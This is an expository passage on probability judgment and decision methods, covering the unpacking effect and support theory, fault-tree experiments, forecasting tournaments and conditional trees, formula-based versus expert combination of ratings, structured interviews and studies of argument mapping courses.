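Two other mistakes make the product too small. People may be reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Twenty steps at 99% give 0.82, but if someone rounds each down to 95%, the product drops to 0.36. The chain may also include steps that aren't necessary. If the owner could pay for the second café out of savings, the product that includes the loan is only the chance of success by one route, and the chances of the other routes have to be added.

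### Adding up a list of cases

Adding the cases' probabilities works if the cases don't overlap and the list is complete. The sum should then equal the direct answer to the whole question, but because of the unpacking effect it is usually higher. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers the best-known explanation, which is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

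Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the theory in two formulas. Each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The other formula compares a general description, such as "homicide" (H), with its cases, such as "homicide by an acquaintance" (H₁) and "homicide by a stranger" (H₂):

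s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Naming an event's cases tends to increase the support people assign to it, and judging the cases one at a time can increase the total further. The original version of support theory assumed that judging the named cases together or separately gives the same total support. Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in 1997 to allow a higher total when the cases are judged separately.

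Suppose "the café closes" has a support of 3 and "the café stays open" has a support of 7. The judged chance of closing is 3/10, or 30%. Someone can change this figure by listing cases, without learning anything new about the café. If they list the ways it could close and the support for closing rises to 5, the judged chance of closing becomes 5/12, or 42%. If they instead list the ways it could stay open and the support for staying open rises to 12, the judged chance of closing falls to 3/15, or 20%.

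Doctors also judge a set of possibilities to be more likely when some of them are named separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50% on average. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, which should have equaled the first group's 50% because both figures cover the same possibilities. Doctors gave gastroenteritis an average of 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

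Memory may be part of the reason, since a list reminds people of things they would have overlooked, but it can't be the whole explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues also described a heart attack patient to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each doctor for the probability of just one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living one to ten years, or living longer. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Doctors don't need reminding that a patient might live for five years, so the researchers attributed this result to attention.

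When there are only two options, support theory predicts that their judged probabilities will add up to 1, because P(A, B) and P(B, A) have the same denominator. If people simply overrated whatever they were asked about, the total would be higher. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students for the chance that the patient would survive his stay in hospital and others for the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%.

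When people judge each of four options, they compare it with a vague "anything else" that lumps the other three together. Suppose all four have equal support, but "anything else" gets only half the support its three members would get separately. Each option then gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the total is 160%. Individuals' totals typically exceed 100% too, not just group averages. In an experiment by Koehler and colleagues, 115 people judged how likely a student was to be majoring in each of four social sciences, given one course the student had taken. Only seven people had totals of 100% or less.

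The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which suit all four majors, than when it was French literature or physics. Evidence that fits every option equally well shouldn't change any of the probabilities, but people tended to raise all of them. Some kinds of evidence therefore make the probabilities less coherent, which complicates the common advice to gather more evidence when judgments look unreliable.

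The unpacking effect is especially large in forecasts of terrorism. Mandel and colleagues report that in two experiments, which Mandel published in 2005, undergraduates forecast the probability of terrorism in general, of acts by Al Qaeda, and of acts by people unconnected with it. The forecasts for the two parts added up to 2.4 times the forecast for the whole. The average part therefore got about 1.2 times the probability of the whole, which breaks the conjunction rule. Intelligence analysts also show the unpacking effect.

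A total of 164% must contain errors, but when a list raises the estimated probability of one event from 30% to 42%, either number could be closer to the truth. Redelmeier and colleagues could check the estimates for the heart attack patient against published survival figures, and all four groups of doctors had guessed too high. The longer list may have helped in the case of the woman with abdominal pain, because appendicitis is a common cause of pain in that spot and a doctor who forgets it is making a mistake. A longer list can plausibly improve people's judgment by reminding them of possibilities they had forgotten, but it will often just inflate the total if it only draws attention to what they already knew.

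Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities described at a similar level of detail, so someone who lists five ways the café could close should also list the ways it could survive.

### What people miss when the list is incomplete

In real life, people aren't given a complete list, so it matters whether they notice what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks such as a leak of nuclear waste, but the one in this study covered the reasons a car might fail to start.

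The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches missing, and the instructions warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved all the failures from the missing branches into "other". The researchers also gave the task to car mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, and the last column of this table is calculated from them.

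| Group | Missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", short tree | If nothing were overlooked | Share of missing failures moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Students attributed most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches still shown. For example, they blamed the battery for 26% of failures with the full tree and 43% with the first short one. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

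With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing failures into "other", compared with only 16% for the students. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as other people, which seems too harsh. But there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, and even the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing.

The fifth column shows the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not how often cars actually fail for each reason. Without repair records, the experiment can't show which tree produced better estimates. If a full list makes people overestimate how often vandalism is the cause, for instance, the short tree could be more accurate on that point. The experiment does show that whoever draws up the list has a lot of influence over the answer.

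In *Fault trees*, people also judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Adding detail without splitting the branches had only small effects. This fits the second formula of support theory, in which judging cases one at a time can add more support than mentioning them together. It also suggests that when people split a question, a cause they divide into five parts may look more important than an equally common cause they leave whole.

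### When more detail makes an event seem less likely

Unpacking an event into cases doesn't always raise its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied whether the listed cases were typical of the event. Listing typical cases made no difference, and listing unusual ones lowered the judged probability. The researchers had predicted the drop because they thought people interpret a category narrowly, in terms of its typical members. For example, "the café closes because of a flood, a lawsuit or some other cause" may turn people's attention to floods and lawsuits and away from running out of money. The drop can't be explained by standard support theory, which implies that naming cases should never reduce support.

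In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that listing an event's cases could often make it seem less likely, especially when the cases already came easily to mind. They explain this by fluency, or how easily people take in a description. In their account, a long list is harder to take in, and people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found conditions in which people's separate probabilities for a complete set of options added up to less than 1.

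These findings make it hard to correct for the unpacking effect with a fixed adjustment. If the summed probabilities were always about 1.5 times too high, a forecaster could divide by 1.5, but the size and even the direction of the error depend on which cases are listed and how readily people would have thought of them without the list.

### Forecasts that researchers can check

Most of these experiments tested coherence, but forecasting tournaments can test accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On yes-or-no questions, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

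The best-known tournaments, which US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, had questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project won, but *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits its success to several things: training against biases, teamwork and prediction markets, elite teams of the best forecasters, and better formulas for combining forecasts. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training, teamwork and grouping the top forecasters together all improved both calibration and resolution, which is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't.

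The project assigned forecasters to training at random, so the 6 to 11% improvement in their Brier scores is good evidence that the training worked. It is much weaker evidence that splitting questions helps. *Developing expert political judgment* lists the principles that the course taught from its third year, such as looking at comparable past cases, updating forecasts and reviewing old mistakes, but splitting a question into parts isn't among them. The closest match is a separate first-year module that taught people to make their probabilities obey the sum rule and to consider best and worst cases. That module also covered assumptions, causes and biases, and the project merged it with the rest of the training a year later. *Developing expert political judgment* calls for research to isolate which parts of the training helped.

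A more recent method, the conditional tree, combines cases and steps. A forecaster picks an earlier event that bears on the main question and judges the main question twice, once assuming the earlier event happens and once assuming it doesn't. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a second chain opens near the café. If the café has a 50% chance of closing when that happens and a 20% chance otherwise, its overall chance is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32%. The gap between 50% and 20% also makes the second chain worth watching, because news about it would change the bank's estimate.

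McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this method on the risks of AI in *Conditional Trees*. They aimed to find informative questions, not to test whether the trees made forecasts more accurate. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series on a forecasting website, the study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters. The main question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, so the forecasts can't get a final score for decades. The series also includes four earlier events that the study found most informative. Their outcomes will show how well people forecast those events, but not whether they correctly judged how much each one changes the main risk.

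The most direct recent test of splitting used language models instead of people. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, on subjects such as regulation, court cases and the economy. On a subset of these, using sub-questions improved the forecasts' Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, a statistically significant gain of about 6%. On the full set, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the forecaster improved the score from 0.149 to 0.134, so splitting seems to have helped a little more than half as much as using the better model.

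But along with the sub-questions, the forecaster also received extra research that the agents carried out two days after the original research. Two days of news can matter a great deal for a question close to its deadline. Language models may also differ from people in how they react to a list of cases, so the result would be weak evidence about human forecasters even if splitting caused all of the improvement. A cleaner test would give every forecaster the same research from the same day and split the question for only half of them.

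## Rating the parts separately and combining them by a fixed rule

The 32% estimate of the café's chance of closing came from a calculation, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2. Someone could judge all three probabilities perfectly and still answer 45% if they combined them by feel. Because combining the parts can add its own error, people can leave that step to a formula while still judging the parts themselves. Researchers do something similar when they adjust analysts' probabilities to add up to 1.

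People's direct answers often disagree with their own answers about the parts. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants forecast whether a decision-maker would act. They then estimated how likely she would think success was, and the lowest probability of success at which she would act. About 70% of the direct forecasts were consistent with the later answers, but nearly 64% of participants gave at least one that wasn't. About 30% of all participants later changed their judgments, but most of the inconsistencies remained. An inconsistency shows that something is wrong, but the error could be in the direct forecast or in the answers about the parts.

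### Hiring a manager for the café

Suppose the café's owner needs a manager. Before meeting anyone, she chooses four attributes and decides how to measure them: running a busy shift, ordering stock, reliability and dealing with people. Applicants will work a trial shift, take a short ordering test, give the name of a past employer and answer the same interview questions. She scores each attribute out of 10 without looking at the other scores, then adds up the four scores. Ideally, different people would score the attributes, because someone who liked an applicant at the interview may mark the trial shift generously, a bias called the halo effect.

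| Applicant | Trial shift | Ordering test | Reliability | Interview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 27 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| Chloe | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 25 |

Ana wins. But if the owner decided by feel, Ben's charm might lead her to count the interview double. Ben would then get the job with 35, ahead of Ana on 32 and Chloe on 31, even though every rating was the same. Counting the interview double makes sense only if interviews predict performance much better than the other measures. The owner may also change her weights from one applicant to the next without noticing, whereas a formula would apply the same weights to everyone.

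She forms an overall opinion only after adding up the scores. She could record it as a fifth score. If she gives Ben 8 and Ana 6, Ben wins by a point, so her opinion can decide a close contest but can't easily make up a large gap.

Neumann (2021) describes a similar rule that adds a test score, a grade and an interview rating with equal weights. The scores need roughly the same spread for this to work. If the ordering test ran from 0 to 100 and everything else from 0 to 10, the test would determine the result in almost every case. Hospitals check newborns with a rule of this kind, the Apgar score. It adds up 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour.

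### Why rough weights are usually good enough

Equal weights can work even though some attributes surely matter more than others. In 1974, the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued that simple weighted sums succeed in many settings because those settings share three features (summarised in Cho, 1992, *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*). A higher score on each attribute is better whatever the other scores are, the scores contain measurement error, and moderately wrong weights make little practical difference.

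The weights matter little, as a small example shows. Suppose the best weights for two uncorrelated scores with equal spreads are 2 and 1, but the owner uses 1 and 1. Her total has a correlation of 3/√10, or about 0.95, with the best total, so it correlates with job performance 95% as strongly as the best total does. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the weights are the same, the figure rises to 98%.

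The choice of attributes matters more. A sum lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which is wrong if an applicant has stolen from a previous employer. The owner should check for theft separately and reject the applicant if she finds it. She can also distort the total by splitting an attribute. In an experiment Cho describes, people evaluating cars gave more total weight to depreciation and running costs, listed separately, than to a single attribute for cost per mile. Equal weights make this problem worse, because replacing "dealing with people" with warmth, confidence and conversation triples its weight.

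She may also leave out an important attribute. Cho notes that such errors are hard to identify, and the car mechanics' failure to notice missing branches of a fault tree suggests that experience only partly prevents them. But a direct judgment can miss the same attribute, and it leaves no list for others to check. If the owner keeps her scores, she can compare them with how her managers performed and add an attribute that would have predicted the failures.

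### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing people's judgments with formulas and concluded that the formulas did better. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) calls the two methods clinical combination, in which a person weighs the information informally, sometimes after discussing it with others, and mechanical combination, in which a formula or other explicit procedure produces the answer. By 1996 there were 136 studies, and the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate.

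Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), put formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of the 136 studies favoured the clinician. Around half the studies or more therefore found no large difference either way. In those cases, a formula's main attractions are that it's cheaper than an expert and gives the same answer every time. The 1996 and 2000 reviews cover the same body of research, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

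The advantage seems larger in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), pooled studies that predicted performance at work and university. Predictions consistently correlated less strongly with outcomes when people combined the information themselves than when they used a formula. For job performance, using a formula improved prediction by more than 50%, according to the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News.

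A 50% improvement in a correlation can make only a modest difference to hiring decisions. If experts' predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with performance, the formula's would have one of 0.45. Assuming normally distributed scores, the chance of picking the better of two random applicants would rise from about 60% to 65%. The formula costs almost nothing, so that gain is well worth having for an employer who hires hundreds of people, but the café's owner, who hires one manager every few years, might never notice it.

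Experts usually predict less accurately than a formula, and lack of context can't explain why. Yarkoni points out in *what Paul Meehl might say about graduate school admissions* that in many of the studies the experts had all the information that went into the formula and still did relatively poorly. Kuncel and colleagues found the same loss of validity among experts who knew the jobs and organisations in question. Experts often object that a formula ignores context. In Meehl's famous example, a man goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than a formula that leaves it out. Experts who know the context presumably do spot a few such exceptions, but they probably also make many that aren't warranted, and each of those reduces their accuracy.

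Medical diagnosis is an exception to the general pattern. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that such rules were rarely better than doctors' judgment. No rule in the comparisons both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and cleared more patients of having the disease. Both measures matter because a rule can catch more cases mostly by lowering the threshold for a positive result, which also sends more healthy people for tests. The review drew on few studies, and it compared doctors with rules applied on their own, so doctors who use a rule as an aid could still do better than either.

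### Interviews with and without a structure

Employers have tested a version of the whole procedure in structured interviews, where the interviewer rates several traits chosen in advance before forming an overall view. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman designed an early structured interview for the Israeli army in 1956. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, recount that interviewers had been giving each recruit a single overall rating, which predicted later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six attributes instead, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty.

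A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old intuitive ratings. The intuitive ratings that interviewers gave after scoring the attributes were also useful, and combining them with the average gave the best predictions. This supports the café owner's use of her overall opinion as a fifth score. The comparison with the old ratings is weaker evidence for the formula itself. Those ratings came from unstructured interviews, so the new interviews may have done better partly because they collected better information.

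The same problem affects modern comparisons, although the difference between the two kinds of interview is well established. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Schmidt and Hunter's influential 1998 review had estimated 0.51 and 0.38. Employers can observe the job performance only of people they hired, so researchers adjust the correlations upwards to account for the applicants who weren't hired. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had often adjusted too much.

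Their revision lowered both estimates but widened the gap. On the same assumptions as before, an employer choosing between two applicants would pick the better one about 64% of the time with structured interviews and 56% with unstructured ones. In structured interviews, employers typically ask everyone the same questions and rate the answers on a set scale, so only part of this gain can come from how they combine the scores.

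### Averaging judgments to reduce random error

A formula can also reduce the random error in the parts. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer worked out when this happens for probability estimates like the café's 32%, which is a weighted average of its chances of closing under different conditions.

Let p be the chance that a second chain opens near the café, a the café's chance of closing if it does, and b its chance of closing if it doesn't. If the errors in these judgments are unrelated, and leaving out one very small term, the spread s of the combined estimate follows from:

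s² = p²·s_a² + (1 − p)²·s_b² + (a − b)²·s_p²

Here s_a, s_b and s_p are the spreads of the three judgments. Suppose each is 10 percentage points, the same as for a direct guess. With the café's numbers, the combined estimate has a spread of about 8 points, so splitting helps even though the parts are no easier to judge than the whole. That couldn't happen when people multiplied estimates with unrelated errors, but averaging lets errors cancel without accumulating.

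The gain disappears if the errors in a and b tend to go in the same direction. Someone in a gloomy mood might set both too high, and the spread would then be slightly more than 10 points. Splitting also does worse than a direct guess if the parts are much harder to judge than the whole. For example, if the errors in all three parts are unrelated and each has a spread of 15 points, the combined estimate has a spread of about 12.

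Cho reports that Ravinder and colleagues concluded that splitting a judgment into parts can reduce error considerably, particularly when people can judge the parts more precisely than the whole, but that adding more parts helps only up to a point. With four equally likely conditions whose probabilities are known, averaging would cut a spread of 10 points to 5. Getting it down to 2.5 would take 16 conditions, and few people could say how likely the café is to close under each one.

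A more consistent estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, because random error is only one kind of error. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) describes two experiments that measured both consistency and accuracy. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by giving conditional probabilities that a formula then combined. The combined answers were more accurate, and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. The formula reduced random error and made the students' probabilities less extreme. Less extreme probabilities improve accuracy for people who are overconfident, but would reduce it for someone who was right to be nearly certain.

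Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, extended the analysis to adding up ratings of attributes, as in the hiring example. Cho tested the effect by asking people to evaluate six imaginary jobs twice, two weeks apart, using anything from one overall rating to 12 specific attributes. With more attributes, the scores changed less between sessions. But the correlation between the two sets of scores didn't improve significantly, so people's rankings of the jobs may have been no more stable. Averages of many ratings tend to bunch together, which could make scores look steadier without making it clearer which job is best. A job seeker or hiring manager mainly needs the order to be right.

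### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

Kahneman and colleagues wanted to bring the benefits of structured interviews to decisions such as whether to buy a company. In their method, the Mediating Assessments Protocol, decision-makers choose a handful of key attributes in advance, assess each one independently on the facts, and put off the overall judgment until they have all the assessments. They may stop early only if they discover a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud.

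Suppose a board is considering an acquisition. The team investigating it ends each chapter of its report with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence counts for or against the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is. Board members consider the ratings one at a time, first individually and then as a group. They wait until they can see all the ratings together before discussing the deal as a whole and voting.

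For decisions that come up often, Kahneman and colleagues recommend ranking each case against earlier ones. They describe a venture capital firm they call VC Co., whose investors compare a founder's technical skills with those of dozens of founders they have met. Asking whether she is among the very best of them is more precise than asking whether her skills are "strong", which two investors can interpret differently.

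The protocol departs from the research on formulas at its last step. Kahneman and colleagues advise against giving the assessments explicit weights and leave the final decision to the executives' judgment, but Kuncel and colleagues found that experts lose validity at this step. Kahneman and colleagues object to explicit weights because criteria can interact (a weak management team matters more in a risky market, for example) and because executives reject them for making decisions mechanical and leaving no room for intuition.

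The practical reason is the more convincing one. Kuncel and colleagues note that resistance is common in hiring too, where practitioners still prefer to combine information themselves despite the evidence. A formula improves nothing if executives ignore it, so a less accurate procedure that they follow could lead to better decisions. As a compromise, the company could calculate the weighted total, show it to the board before the vote and ask for written reasons if the board departs from it. The board would still be free to decide, and the company could later check whether departing from the total had led to better results.

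Kahneman and colleagues did not test the whole protocol quantitatively. Most of their evidence concerns its separate elements and comes from hiring. Members of VC Co. told them that the protocol saved time and pointed to several investments where they believed it had led to a clearly better decision, but according to the article, quantitative effects "will take years to assess". The investors' impressions can't show whether the protocol improved their decisions, since they don't know what they would have decided without it. A firm that considers hundreds of investments could find out by randomly assigning some of them to its old procedure. It would also have to track the companies it turned down to see whether it was right to reject them.

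## Whether courses in argument mapping teach people to reason better

A scoring rule helps only while someone is using it, so the café's owner would have to fill in a new table for her next manager. Teachers of argument mapping, by contrast, expect students who have drawn many maps to follow and judge arguments better even without a map.

Students who take argument mapping courses usually improve on reasoning tests. But they also get far more practice and feedback than most university students, and very few studies separate the effect of the diagrams from the effect of the extra work.

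### How to draw a map

Suppose a local newspaper prints this letter:

> The council should let the café put tables on the pavement. Tables would bring more people into the street, and the other shops need customers. The café would also pay the council $3,000 a year for the space. Some people say wheelchair users couldn't get past, but the pavement is four metres wide.

Anyone mapping the letter first has to find its conclusion. Here the conclusion is the opening sentence, but many writers never state theirs. Twardy, in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (2004), describes a real letter about the theory that Shakespeare was Italian because he set almost half his plays in Italy. The writer asked whether Isaac Asimov, who set almost all his novels in outer space, was a Martian. Twardy's students disagreed widely about the conclusion of this very short letter. The writer never stated it,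 but it is presumably that a story's setting is poor evidence of where its author came from.

The next step is to group the other claims into reasons, keeping linked premises together. In the café letter, "Tables would bring more people into the street" and "The other shops need customers" form one reason, and the $3,000 is a separate one. If the other shops already had plenty of customers, the first reason would fail but the second would be unaffected. Twardy found that the most common mistake, even among very bright students, was treating premises that depend on each other as separate reasons.

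Most arguments also depend on unstated premises. Neil Thomason, a philosopher who taught mapping at Melbourne, devised two rules for finding them. Under the "Rabbit Rule", every important term in the conclusion must appear in each reason. The letter's conclusion is about what the council should do, but the claim about the $3,000 contains no "should", so the map needs a premise that supplies one. Under the "Holding Hands" rule, every important term in a premise must also appear in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. The letter mentions people in the street and then customers for the other shops, but doesn't connect them. This gap is probably the letter's weakest point, because people who sit down for a coffee may not buy anything next door.

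With the objections added and the unstated premises in square brackets, the finished map looks like this:

- The council should let the café put tables on the pavement.
  - Because: Tables on the pavement would bring more people into the street. [More people in the street would mean more customers for the other shops.] The other shops need customers. [The council should let a business do things that bring other shops the customers they need.]
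  - Because: The café would pay the council $3,000 a year for the space. [The council should let a business put tables on the pavement if it pays for the space.]
  - However: Wheelchair users couldn't get past the tables. [The council shouldn't let a business put tables where wheelchair users can't get past.]
    - However: The pavement is four metres wide. [The tables would leave enough of it clear for a wheelchair.]

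Someone can now judge the argument from the bottom up. They could use a tape measure to check whether the tables leave enough room. If any premise within a reason is unsupported, that whole reason fails.

Thomason's rules apply to the words of an argument, not their meaning. For example, this argument satisfies both rules: "A crust of bread is better than nothing, and nothing is better than a thick juicy steak, so a crust of bread is better than a thick juicy steak." People can also supply an unstated premise that is stronger than the author intended. When Twardy's students mapped a text on cognitive bias, they often added the premise that people see what they expect, which he thought described delusion better than ordinary bias.

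Making these decisions is slow. Twardy needed more than an hour to map an argument by the philosopher David Hume that he felt he already understood well. He had never asked himself whether Hume's points formed a chain or supported the conclusion separately.

### Practice and feedback

Twardy taught his mapping course at the University of Melbourne, where van Gelder had developed it. About 135 first-year students attended the lectures and met in nine smaller classes in a computer lab. They made maps in groups with software that handled the layout, then put them on a shared screen for everyone to discuss. The course had four modules, each with practice exercises, about six homework problems and an exam. The homework was supposed to take five to ten hours per module, but van Gelder doubted that students spent nearly that long.

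Students in courses like this usually begin by mapping short texts by other people. Van Gelder describes two other common exercises, in which students map their own argument before writing an essay or turn a finished map back into prose. The exercises get harder as the course goes on.

Feedback was the hardest thing to provide. Twardy's tutors had time to mark only two problems from each homework set. The maps made marking easier, because a tutor could write "RR" beside a reason that broke the Rabbit Rule and leave the student to find the missing premise. Twardy thought students would improve considerably more if they got marked work back every week.

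### Gains on the California test

Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming published the best-known results from the Melbourne course in 2004. They gave students the multiple-choice California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the beginning and end of a semester. Its questions look very different from mapping exercises. In one that Twardy gives as typical, Susan and Andrew both eat out when Mark is late for dinner, and students choose which statement must then be true. According to van Gelder, scores rose by around 20%, an effect size of about 0.87.

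The better of each student's two results on these tests counted for up to 5% of their course mark. This was meant to make students try equally hard both times. But they knew they could make up for a bad first result after a semester of teaching, so some may have tried less hard on the first test, which would exaggerate the gain.

Twardy's department at Monash University had accepted a challenge to compare its teaching with Melbourne's, and its students had improved far less. Twardy initially suspected that Melbourne's students were responding to van Gelder's enthusiasm for a method he had invented, so he took over the Melbourne lectures to find out. Although he was new to the material and thought he taught the first half badly, his students gained 0.72, compared with about 0.8 under van Gelder. The lecturer's enthusiasm therefore probably explains little of the gain. The test was imperfect,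 because van Gelder still taught two of the nine smaller classes and had written the course materials.

Other courses produced smaller gains on the same test. Twardy gives a typical gain of 0.3, and 0.5 for a critical thinking course at McMaster University in Canada. He acknowledges that none of these classes was a true control group, since they differed in lecturer, size, students and much else. They also differed in the amount of teaching; the critical thinking course at Monash, for example, had only six weeks of lectures.

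### Comparing gains from different studies

By 2015, van Gelder had pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester mapping courses, many of them unpublished. The average gain was about 0.7. In the 15 most intensive courses, where mapping was the main activity and students had plenty of homework and skilled instructors, it was 0.85. To estimate how much of the 0.7 gain was due to mapping, he compared it with averages from two other reviews, which were about 0.11 for a semester of college and 0.34 for teaching critical thinking by any method. The differences suggest that mapping courses add about 0.6 to the gain from an ordinary semester and beat other critical thinking courses by about 0.36.

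This is weak evidence, partly because the same improvement gives a larger effect size when students' scores are less spread out. Selective universities admit students of fairly similar ability, and Twardy estimates that Melbourne's arts faculty took only the top 5 to 7% of applicants. Students in the other studies may also have had less reason to try hard on the second test if it didn't count towards their marks.

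Studies can also differ in whether they have a control group. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* summarises a larger review, published by Abrami and colleagues in 2015. Across 341 studies of relatively high quality, teaching critical thinking had an average effect of 0.30. This figure compares students who had the teaching with students who didn't, so it excludes improvement that would have happened anyway. The 0.7 for mapping includes that improvement, so comparing the two figures directly would overstate the effect of mapping.

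A study in Ireland shows how misleading a before-and-after gain can be. Dwyer (2011), in *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, reports experiments that he later published with Hogan and Stewart, and that van Gelder included in his pool. In one, 43 psychology students took a six-week online course in critical thinking taught with maps, and 31 had no training. Before and after the course, both groups took the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which has open-ended questions about everyday situations.

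| Group | Overall, before | Overall, after | Argument analysis, before | Argument analysis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping course | 96.4 | 108.4 | 22.7 | 24.3 |
| No training | 87.6 | 98.6 | 22.0 | 21.0 |

The mapping students gained 12 points overall and the control group, which had no training, gained 11, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Dividing the mapping group's gain by the standard deviation of its first scores gives an effect size of about 0.8, close to van Gelder's average for intensive courses. Dwyer describes the mapping group as outperforming the control group overall. Its final scores were higher, but most of that lead existed before the course began.

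The results are more encouraging for argument analysis, the part of the test closest to what the course taught. Mapping students' scores rose by 1.6 points while the other students' fell by 1.0, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. However, only 74 of the 247 students who started the first tests finished the study. Those who stayed may have been unusually keen, especially in the group that had a course to complete.

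### The Princeton seminar

The most impressive results come from a seminar for first-year students at Princeton University. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) compared 105 students who took the seminar between 2013 and 2017 with 56 who didn't. They couldn't assign students at random, so they mainly recruited controls who had been interested in the seminar but didn't get a place. These controls are a much better comparison than students with no interest in the subject, but the students admitted to the seminar may have been the more promising applicants.

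The seminar ran for 12 weeks in classes of 15. In each three-hour session, students worked in groups of two or three to map passages by philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and David Lewis, while three instructors helped them. They also spent about five and a half hours a week on homework. For the first four weeks they filled in the blanks in partly finished maps, and after that they made their own. Instructors held weekly help sessions. Students revised their maps before handing them in, then received detailed written comments. The instructors rarely explained the readings, because they wanted students to work out the arguments for themselves.

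At the beginning and end of the semester, both groups took Logical Reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Half the students took one version first and half took the other. Seminar students got 2.6 more questions right at the end than at the beginning, while the controls improved by about 0.5. Cullen and colleagues report the difference as an effect size of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

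That figure makes the effect look larger than it would on the usual scale. It matches the difference in gains, 2.1 questions, divided by the standard deviation of the gains, about 3. Dividing by the standard deviation of students' scores on the first test, 4.1, as is usual, gives about 0.5.

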